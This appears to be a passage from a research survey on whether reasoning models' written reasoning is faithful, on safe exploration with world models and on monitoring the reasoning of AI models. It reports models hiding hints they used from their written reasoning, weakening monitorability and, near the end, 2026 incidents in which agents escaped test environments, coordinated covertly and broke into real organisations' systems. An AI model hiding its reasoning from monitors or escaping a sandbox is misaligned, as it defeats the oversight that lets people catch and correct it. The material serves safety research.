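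Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of single steps in newer models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and recorded how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer. A step may seem useless only because earlier steps contain the same information, so they repeated the comparison with the earlier numbers changed too. A step's score is the average of the two effects:

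score = ½ (|p₁ − p₂| + |p₃ − p₄|)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities with the step intact and with it changed, when the earlier steps are intact, and p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding probabilities when the earlier steps are changed. If changing the step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second, the score is ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16.

On competition maths problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's reasoning steps and nearly 60% of the smaller Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. These low-scoring steps were mixed in with ones that mattered. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy.

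### Checks that leave the answer unchanged

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what reasoning models do after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight models and marked every point where a response reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the reflections after the first answer confirmed the previous answer, and for most models under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

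The checks may still have been real. Most first answers in these tests were right, so a working check would usually have confirmed them. Kang and colleagues also counted only changes made after a complete answer, so they did not count cases where a model abandoned a bad method before reaching one.

A better test is to plant an error and see whether the check catches it. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the numbers that came before a correct check. In one example, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored the check and answered wrongly. Steering a model's activity could also make it use some checks it had been ignoring.

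Changes of approach are not a reliable sign of insight either. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million responses, mostly from small models, and found such changes in about 6% of them. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 28% of the time when it changed approach and 66% when it did not. Models change approach more often on problems they are failing, which explains some of this gap. But for a smaller Qwen model, responses with a change were still about 8 percentage points less accurate after the researchers controlled for the problem, possibly because those attempts were already going wrong.

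### Reading the answer early

If a model settles on its answer early, researchers may be able to detect that answer before the model writes it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from unfinished reasoning. They used a probe, made the models answer partway through their reasoning, and had another model look for an answer in the text so far.

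On MMLU, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before the model reading the text could find an answer in it. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured this difference by comparing how fast the probe and the text-reading model improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its text lagged behind its activity even on hard questions.

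In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2, then switched when the model wrote about the difference between the versions. Reconsiderations and sudden realisations were about twice as common per step in the less confident responses, which suggests they often reflect real uncertainty.

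However, a probe can detect the name a model is about to write instead of its final answer, because the model's activity has to represent that name just before writing it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time. It could identify the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was easier to decode than the option about to appear. Boppana's MMLU result therefore seems sound, especially since making the model answer early gave a similar result without a probe.

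Models can also settle early on problems they cannot solve without reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only responses where reasoning had made a large difference. They asked the model for an answer after every sentence and found that it usually settled on one in a single step. On average, Gemma 4 26B did so after 13–23% of the reasoning, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The answer then stayed the same, although much of the remaining reasoning looked like doubt and rechecking.

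Other models decide late. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes on a model that chooses actions and can decline to act. The probes' score for predicting the decision, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, about what the text alone allowed. It reached 0.976 at the end. A probe at the end may only read back what the model has written, but the low earlier scores suggest that the model had not decided in advance.

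Steering can test whether an early answer affects the final one. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read ordinary language models' answers before the reasoning began. They had some success with one reasoning model too, but little success changing its answer by steering.

### Hints that the model does not mention

A researcher can add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and its reasoning should mention the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

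*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including supposedly leaked answers. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the hinted answer over the right one. The table shows where the models mentioned the hint in these cases.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the reasoning and the visible answer | 32.4% |
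| In the visible answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning therefore mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, far more than in Anthropic's study. But Young searched for words such as "professor" and "pattern", so a response could count as mentioning the hint without saying that the hint affected the answer. Young notes that how researchers classify responses can change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points.

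*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving something out is different from misreporting it. Allowing longer responses raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. A hint can also affect the written reasoning without being mentioned in it, for example by leading the model to look for arguments for the answer it suggests. An unmentioned hint therefore shows that the written reasoning is incomplete, but the steps that do appear may still have affected the answer.

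### Text that helps whatever it contains

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy. They concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why reasoning helps. Newer models can benefit from such filler, however. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition maths from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without written reasoning.

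Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a larger effect on chains of equations. For example, to find 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the model has to work out that da is 81 before it can get 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on these problems, but only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall two facts and add them.

The researchers could read intermediate values, such as the 81, from the model's activity at the filler tokens. When they copied this activity from one problem into another, the answer changed in 35% of 409 pairs, but it became the other problem's answer in only 6%. The model was therefore computing at the filler positions, although the dots themselves contained no reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), however, filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables but not do arithmetic,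 and it helped less than real written reasoning.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University went further by training models on reasoning about the wrong problem (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). They trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and a correct route. For a second set of models, they shuffled the records so that each maze had another maze's record. The table shows how often the models found a valid route in new mazes of the type they had trained on.

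| Training examples | Corridor mazes | Corridor mazes, after reinforcement learning | Cave-like mazes | Cave-like mazes, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct search records | 79.9% | 89.6% | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Records from other mazes | 83.3% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were solving, yet they did better than the models trained on correct records. The group's *Position* (2025) suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may matter more than what the text means.

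These were small models trained for a single task, so the result may not apply to a general reasoning model. It also leaves open whether correct records help a model that writes them. On corridor mazes, the models trained on correct records wrote a fully valid search in 97.7% of the cases where they found a route, and they may have relied on that search. On cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised the success rate but reduced the share of successful routes that came with a valid search from 81.1% to 43.4%.

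### Problems that need the text

The AI evaluation organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that written reasoning can be informative even if it omits some of what influenced the answer. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad, which a model needs when a problem has too many steps to solve in one pass.

On Brauer and colleagues' equations, DeepSeek V3 formed the intermediate values in much the same order with filler dots as when it answered at once, but spread them over the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared in the model's activity just before it wrote that value, which suggests that it was working out the problem as it wrote.

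Experiments with hints give similar evidence. Scott Emmons and colleagues found that models often follow a simple hint while concealing that they used it, but rarely manage this when the hint takes several steps to work out. A later replication with newer models found the same.

Scalena and colleagues tested directly whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, using problems from the 2025 AIME. When they changed 20% of the numbers in the reasoning up to the point where gpt-oss-20b settled on its answer, the model gave the same answer only 61% of the time. When they changed 20% of the numbers after that point, it gave the same answer 95% of the time. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because in the first condition they also removed the later text, where the model might have detected the errors.

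They also found signs that the model had tried and dropped hypotheses. In many responses to competition maths problems, gpt-oss-20b would have confidently given a different answer if stopped earlier. These responses were more than twice as long as those in which it went straight to its final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same intermediate guesses.

This is good evidence that the model forms candidates and that the text affects which one it chooses. It is weaker evidence that the model drops a guess because of a consequence it has written down. Researchers could test that in the shirt example by changing the predicted sale price from £38.40 to £40 and letting the model continue. If the model then kept £48, that would show that its answer depended on the written check.

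## Using imagined outcomes to explore safely

An agent that learns by trial and error will make errors, and some of them do lasting damage. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports that in a car-racing game, a model-free agent that practised in the game itself spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe, before it reached its best score. Its reward did not specifically discourage driving on the grass, but the first few trips might have wrecked a real car. Agents that practised only in a learned simulator had no unsafe steps during training.

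Researchers call this problem safe exploration. They usually give the agent a cost, c, at each step as well as a reward, r. A robot might get a cost of 1 for every collision. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ rₜ] while keeping E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where d is the limit on the total cost of an episode. With a single score, an agent that gained 10 for a delivery and lost 1 for each collision would accept nine collisions to make the delivery. With a separate limit, no reward can make up for exceeding d. But the limit applies to the average, so a d of 0.1 still allows one collision every ten episodes.

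A model-free agent learns how much harm an action causes by taking it. An agent with a world model can also learn to predict harm, simulate a policy's outcomes, and reject the policy before trying it if the predicted harm exceeds the limit.

### Penalising danger a few steps ahead

Suppose an agent is driving a car towards a pedestrian. Above a certain speed, the car will hit the pedestrian even if the agent brakes immediately. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such a state irrecoverable, because no accident has happened yet but every sequence of actions leads to one. To avoid these states, the agent only has to look ahead for as long as it takes to stop the car.

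In this method, an engineer lists the accidents but does not have to work out which states are irrecoverable. When a rollout reaches an accident, the agent stays there and gets a reward of −C on every later step. C has to be large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain on the way. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an irrecoverable state always leads to an accident within H steps, it is enough that

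C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty C must be above 0.11 if accidents follow within 10 steps, and above 1.73 if they can take up to 100 steps. A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the agent can collect more reward before the accident and discounts the penalty more heavily.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots that had to move forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to avoid hitting its head on the ground. Their agent trained on ten-step rollouts that started from real states, much like Dreamer's. It earned at least as much reward as model-free safety methods, with a fraction of the violations. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed learning. The agent still collected its first data by acting at random, before it had a model that could predict violations.

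### Planning with a cost limit

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added cost predictions to DreamerV3. One version of their agent plans afresh at every decision:

1. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and runs each one through the world model.
2. It predicts the reward and cost of each sequence.
3. If enough sequences stay within the cost limit, it keeps the ones among them with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps the sequences with the lowest cost.
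4. It samples new sequences similar to those it kept. After six rounds, it takes the first action of a sequence from the final set.

Another version uses background planning, which makes it faster when it acts. It trains its policy on rollouts to maximise

reward − λ(cost − d)

where λ works like a price. Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit. Suppose d is 2, a fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and a slow route has a reward of 8 and a cost of 1. With λ at 0.5, the fast route scores 9 and the slow one 8.5. With λ at 1, they score 8 and 9, so the agent switches to the slow route.

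The table compares this second version with ordinary DreamerV3 after training. In Car-Racing, the cost is the number of steps on which a wheel skids. In FormulaOne, the agent has to avoid barriers and fences.

| Task | Agent | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
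| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

DreamerV3 was not trained to reduce these costs, so the table mainly shows how much reward SafeDreamer gives up for safety, which is less than 2% in Car-Racing and about a fifth in FormulaOne. The table also shows results only for fully trained agents. SafeDreamer acted in the FormulaOne environment for about 1.5 million steps before its cost came close to zero.

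The researchers usually set the limit at 2 instead of 0. Their cost predictors gave slightly positive values even for completely safe states, so with a limit of 0 the planner might have rejected every plan. They also found that training the model to reconstruct its observations greatly affected how well the agent reduced costs, as the earlier vase example would suggest.

### When three models disagree

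As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use an ensemble of models, like the one in the earlier example of the unfamiliar jump. They require the agent to stay within the cost limit according to every model:

max over models f of cost(π, f) ≤ d

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 1 and three models, which disagree about a ramp.

| Route | Reward | Cost, model 1 | Cost, model 2 | Cost, model 3 | Average cost | Highest cost |
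|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Top of the ramp and back | 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Down the ramp | 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

A robot that relied on the average would go down the ramp, which has the highest reward and an average cost of 0.9. ActSafe rules out the ramp because model 3 predicts a cost of 2.4.

If the robot then only maximised reward, it would always take the corridor and never find out whether model 3 was right. ActSafe therefore ignores reward in its first phase. It considers only policies that every model predicts will be safe enough, and chooses the one whose predicted results differ most between models. Here that is probably the trip to the top of the ramp. If the wheels grip well there, model 3's prediction for the whole ramp may fall to 0.8, and the robot can then use the ramp. If the wheels slip, the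 other models' predictions will rise, and the robot will have learned about the danger without going down.

On two simple balancing tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties while learning. A version that used only the average prediction incurred some, but ended with a higher reward. With camera images, ActSafe first needed 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total. The researchers did not penalise unsafe behaviour during those steps. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the safety limit much less than earlier methods, including SafeDreamer's background version.

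A later method from the same group, described in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), keeps a cautious policy in reserve. The agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes its next action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the total exceeds the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. For example, with a limit of 5 and a cost so far of 3, the agent goes ahead if the estimate is 1.5, for a total of 4.5, but not if it is 2.5, for a total of 5.5.

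The agent also practises in its world model, where a rollout ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over. The agent then receives only the reward the cautious policy is expected to earn, so it learns to look for better routes that don't trigger the switch to that policy.

Wendl and colleagues tested this on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout learning. This is the best evidence here that a world model can make real trial and error safer, though it comes from one small car and one task.

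### Filters that check each action

A safety filter checks each action that a policy or human operator proposes for a robot, and replaces the dangerous ones. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that works on a world model's latent states and is meant to prevent accidents that are hard to define in equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

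A classifier, ℓ, learns from labelled images to give a latent state z a negative score if an accident is visible and a positive score otherwise. The filter also has to recognise when an accident has become unavoidable. It therefore learns a safety value from rollouts:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted next state. Suppose a robot has just yanked up the closed end of the bag. No sweets have fallen out, so ℓ might be 1. But if even the best next action leads to a state with a value of −1, V is also −1. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier recognised the accident at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. The safety value had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

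Before each action, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to and looks up that state's safety value. If the value is too low, a second policy, trained to keep the safety value as high as possible, takes over. Like the small-maze agent, the filter tests an action internally by predicting one step and then using a stored score.

The researchers tested the filter on a real robot arm, using a policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. The robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four, it dropped only one sweet. The filter didn't interfere with a policy that already lifted the bag well.

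*WAtcher* (2026) tested how much such a check gains from predicting the result of the particular action. A monitor that saw only the current camera images became 1.1 percentage points more accurate when it also received the future that the robot's policy had imagined while choosing what to do. It became 4.8 points more accurate when it received a future imagined for the exact action under review. (The measure averages accuracy on safe and unsafe cases.)

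### Asking people about imagined behaviour

All these methods need someone to say what counts as an accident. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, which uses a world model to generate examples of behaviour for a person to judge. The person might mark an imagined car leaving the track as bad. ReQueST trains a reward model on these judgements, then looks for new examples that would improve the reward model most. The agent can therefore learn that leaving the track is bad without doing it.

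ReQueST can also reveal mistakes in the reward model. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to driving in circles, the person may see an imagined car doing this and correct the score before anyone uses the agent. In simulated navigation and car racing experiments, ReQueST learned accurate reward models with fewer questions than the comparison methods. But the most informative examples are not always realistic, and the best balance between realism and informativeness varied by task.

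Nakamura and colleagues' safety filter needs retraining for each new kind of accident. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user change the filter's constraint while the robot is running by giving the filter an image of what to avoid.

ReQueST still needs a world model that can simulate a car leaving the track. According to *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), the original version learned its model from random actions in the environment. Random actions are harmless in a racing game but would be dangerous in a real car.

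### Accidents that the model has never seen

A world model learns about danger from examples, so it is least reliable where its training data contains no accidents. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data from a simulated car that had never entered one of two forbidden areas. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place if it drove into that area. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car enter.

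Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. Their filter treated a position as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision, because the model had not learned that the car could turn right.

Seo and colleagues treat unfamiliar situations as accidents. Their filter, UNISafe, measures how much several models' predictions of the next latent state differ and blocks an action if they differ too much. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

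| Filter | Succeeded safely | Accident | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Blocks known dangers | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with ordinary randomness also counted as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The most cautious filter had the fewest accidents but also completed the fewest tasks. UNISafe also reduced accidents when a real robot arm replayed 50 action sequences that had previously knocked over a Jenga tower.

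In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how a filter that relies on disagreement between models can fail. They trained models on a car, then added a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The models' predictions still agreed there, and the filter failed to prevent a crash.

Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. If recent predictions have been far off, it considers a wider range of possible next states and uses the lowest safety value among them. This prevented the crash, and the method also reduced failures on real hardware. The filter starts out cautious because it can only respond to errors after they occur, but a car that first meets ice at high speed may still crash before the filter adjusts.

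None of these checks helps if the latent state leaves out the hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. If a full cup and an empty one have the same latent state, the filter must either allow the agent to tip over both or block it from tipping over either.

### What the guarantees assume

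Several of these methods come with mathematical proofs of safety, but the proofs depend on strong assumptions.

| Method | What the proof shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | The agent chooses a safe action if the model predicts a high enough value for one | The model's range of predictions always includes what really happens, and accidents follow irrecoverable states within a known time |
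| As and colleagues | Expected cost very probably stays within the limit in every episode | The environment changes smoothly, the models' error estimates are sound, and the agent starts with at least one safe policy |
| Wendl and colleagues | The same | Similar conditions, plus a cautious policy that is safe enough to fall back on from any state |
| Cao and Bansal | Prediction errors rarely exceed the range that the filter considers | New runs resemble the ones used to set the filter's maximum range |

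The last guarantee limits prediction errors but does not limit accidents. The programs researchers run can also differ from those in the proofs. For example, Thomas and colleagues proved their result for an agent that assumes the worst prediction, but the agent they ran used the average prediction because assuming the worst made it explore too little. Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their filter because errors in the world model, the classifier and the safety value could combine.

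The most important assumption is that the agent has a safe policy to start from. Developers can get this first policy from recordings of careful behaviour or from a simulator, as Wendl and colleagues did for their race car. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies in a learned video model so that collisions during training happen only in generated video, but the model also has to learn what a collision looks like.

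Another option is to cause accidents on purpose where they do little harm. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations of the robot spilling sweets, and Seo and colleagues included 90 failed attempts at Jenga in their training data. Developers can't let a robot injure people to collect examples, so for the most serious accidents they have to rely on simulators and on making the robot stop when its predictions are uncertain.

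## Whether agents that fail only in simulation leave fewer warning signs

Without a safety filter, Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm spilled sweets, and anyone watching could see that it lifted open bags badly. With the filter on, it spilled them less often, but the policy still proposed the same bad movements. Someone who had seen only the filtered robot might trust it with a more dangerous task, such as lifting a pan of hot oil.

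Small public failures show people what an agent tends to do before it does something serious. An agent that screens its actions internally will probably stop the small, familiar failures first, because its world model learned from the most examples of them. Such an agent may therefore look safer than it is, and its first visible mistake may be severe.

### An invented office agent

Suppose an agent tidies a company's shared files and tends to treat old files as unwanted. Over a year, it considers 1,010 bad deletions. In 1,000 of them, someone would lose a document and have to restore it from a backup. The other 10 would destroy records that have no backup.

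The agent's world model has learned from many complaints about missing documents, so its screen stops 99% of the minor deletions. The model has no examples of severe deletions, so it wrongly predicts that nobody will miss those records, and the screen stops none of the 10. The table compares this screen with two alternatives. All the numbers are invented.

| Screen | Minor failures | Severe failures | Minor failures per severe one | Chance that the first visible failure is severe |
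|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1% |
| Stops 99% of minor deletions and no severe ones | 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Stops 99% of both | 10 | 0.1 on average | 100 | 1% |

The agent's screen cuts visible failures from 1,010 to 20 and almost eliminates the minor failures that could have warned people. The last row shows that this happens only if the screen is worse at catching severe failures than minor ones. Such a gap is plausible because severe accidents are rare in training data, and a world model can misclassify an unfamiliar danger as safe, as happened with Seo and colleagues' simulated car.

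How much the lost warnings matter depends on what people would have done with them. Suppose that after 50 minor failures, someone works out that the agent misjudges old files and corrects it. If the failures come in random order and there is no screen, the correction comes before any severe failure about 60% of the time. With the screen, there are never more than 10 minor failures, so a severe failure always comes first. But if nobody investigates the complaints, or if the severe deletions have a different cause, the minor failures would not have helped anyone prevent the severe ones, and the screen does only good.

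### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Safety researchers have long argued about whether minor accidents give warning of fatal ones. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and proposed that for each major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, describe two objections. The first is that Heinrich's original data are unavailable, so nobody can check the ratio. The second, from Manuele, is that fatal accidents often happen without any warning from lesser ones.

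Yorio and Moore tested the idea on 13 years of records from more than 25,000 US mines. Mines with more low-severity incidents in one year were more likely to have a fatal accident the next. More severe incidents predicted fatal accidents better than milder ones did, as Heinrich's theory implies, but this pattern depended on how the researchers classified severity.

Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, studied mines over a later period that partly overlapped with the first. After adjusting for hours worked, they found that each extra near miss was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal accident the following year, which would compound to about 34% for ten. Permanently disabling injuries, the worst short of death, did not significantly predict fatal accidents.

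The near misses in these records included roof falls, fires and explosions that happened not to hurt anyone. A roof fall in an empty tunnel can have the same cause as one that kills a miner, so it makes sense that these events give some warning.

By contrast, Barnett (1997) found in *Up Where We Belong?* that major US airlines with more incidents between 1990 and early 1996 had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths (a correlation of −0.10). For serious non-fatal accidents alone, the correlation was −0.34. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per US domestic flight doubled, while the risk of death per flight fell by two-thirds.

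Barnett's correlations are uncertain because there were only a few major airlines and very few fatal crashes. Careful airlines may also report more incidents. Reporting seems to matter in mines too. Yorio and colleagues found that near-miss reports rose by 67% in the year after a fatal accident. The mines may have become more dangerous, but it seems at least as likely that people became more willing to report.

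Individual cases show more clearly how a small failure can warn of a large one. TWA Flight 514 crashed near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilot misunderstood an ambiguous message from air traffic control. According to AOPA, an association of American pilots, another airline had told its own pilots about a similar near miss before the crash, but not other airlines. The US then set up a national system for reporting near misses, which has led to hundreds of safety improvements.

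A near miss can also reassure people when it should worry them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) cites decades of research in which success often led to complacency and failure led to improvement. Near misses "may masquerade as success", according to Georgetown University's account of the study.

In construction, minor injuries have fallen for decades while deaths have fallen much less. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, therefore suggest measuring safeguards instead of accidents. They looked at hazards with enough energy to kill, such as a load hanging from a crane, and measured how many had a safeguard that would work even if someone made a mistake. Across 31 utility and construction organisations, those with more of these safeguards had fewer serious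 injuries and deaths over long periods. But organisations with fewer past injuries also tended to have more safeguards, so ordinary injury counts still had some use.

Small failures seem to be useful warnings when they share a cause with large ones and people report them, but a count of small failures is a poor guide by itself. Before the office agent deleted anything, a company following Bayona's approach could find out how many of the files the agent can delete have no backup, and whether anything besides its own prediction would stop it.

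### Less harm and a longer log

The screen is meant to prevent failures, even if that leaves fewer warning signs, but how much harm it prevents depends on the severe failures it misses. If losing a record is 10 times as bad as losing a document, the office agent's screen cuts total harm by 90%, from 1,100 units to 110. If losing a record is 1,000 times as bad, the screen cuts harm by only 9%, from 11,000 units to 10,010.

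A second reply is that the company can log the failures the agent only imagined. The office agent could record all 1,010 candidates with its predictions. A person reading the log would find 990 rejected deletions, nearly as many warnings as without the screen, and nobody would have lost those documents. The reader could notice that the agent keeps proposing to delete old files and correct the habit before the agent destroys a record. The log would also include the 10 severe deletions, but they would be listed as approved actions, with a prediction that nobody would mind.

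Such a log is less useful to outsiders because usually only the company can read it, whereas customers and journalists can see a public failure. The warning before the TWA crash similarly stayed within one airline. An AI company could find a dangerous tendency in its agent's logs and fix it without telling other companies whose agents have the same problem.

The agent's mistaken predictions may also show up during harmless actions. Suppose it moves an old folder to an archive, predicting that nobody will open it for a month, and three people open it the next day. The company then knows that the agent misjudges old folders, although nothing is lost. Cao and Bansal's safety filter becomes more cautious in response to such errors. However, comparing predictions with outcomes only tests predictions about actions the agent takes, and it may miss an error that affects a few unusual files.

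### Which records people can read

A log is useful only if someone can understand it. Agents that test actions internally leave very different records.

| Record | What a reader can see | What a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer's simulated actions | Each action, its predicted result in words, and its rating | Details that the description leaves out |
| MuZero's search tree | The moves it considered, their values and how often it tried them | What the latent states represent |
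| Dreamer's rollouts | Reconstructed images of imagined situations | Why the trained agent takes a particular action, since the rollouts took place during training |
| A reasoning model's written reasoning | Drafts, checks and reasons in ordinary language | Anything that the model works out without writing it down |

If the office agent used a search like MuZero's, the log might show that deleting a folder had a value of 0.9, but not that the agent thought the folder was a duplicate. A decoder could help, but it may miss details and cannot recover a hazard that the world model leaves out, like the vase in the earlier example.

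Written reasoning is the easiest of these records to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends that automated monitors read it and flag suspicious cases. A person can then review the planned action, or the system can block it. The paper also argues that written reasoning could reveal a model's goals early, "even if the model takes no misaligned actions". If so, written reasoning could replace some of the warnings that an internal screen removes.

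Korbak and colleagues expect monitoring a model's written reasoning to work best on hard tasks, for which current models need to write down intermediate steps. They call this opportunity fragile because models trained only to get right answers may drift away from readable language, and new designs may reason in latent states instead of words. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. A written record with no warning signs is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the written reasoning may itself be inaccurate.

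*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says monitoring can fail because the reasoning lacks the relevant information, because the information is there but hard to understand, or because the monitor misjudges clear information. The researchers improved monitoring by training models to be easier to monitor, though they do not yet know how well the gains survive further training. Developers can also track part of the problem with few resources. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model rate how easy a chain of thought is to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains.

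When UK AISI tests models before release, it tracks the properties that make them possible to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended. The argument that logs can replace public failures as warning signs is therefore weaker for newer models, unless developers keep those models' reasoning readable.

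### The incidents of 2026

So far, capable agents have failed where people can see it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's later report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how the agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board.

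Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the disclosure also led the company to check its own tests. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. None of the three organisations had noticed. The instructions had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

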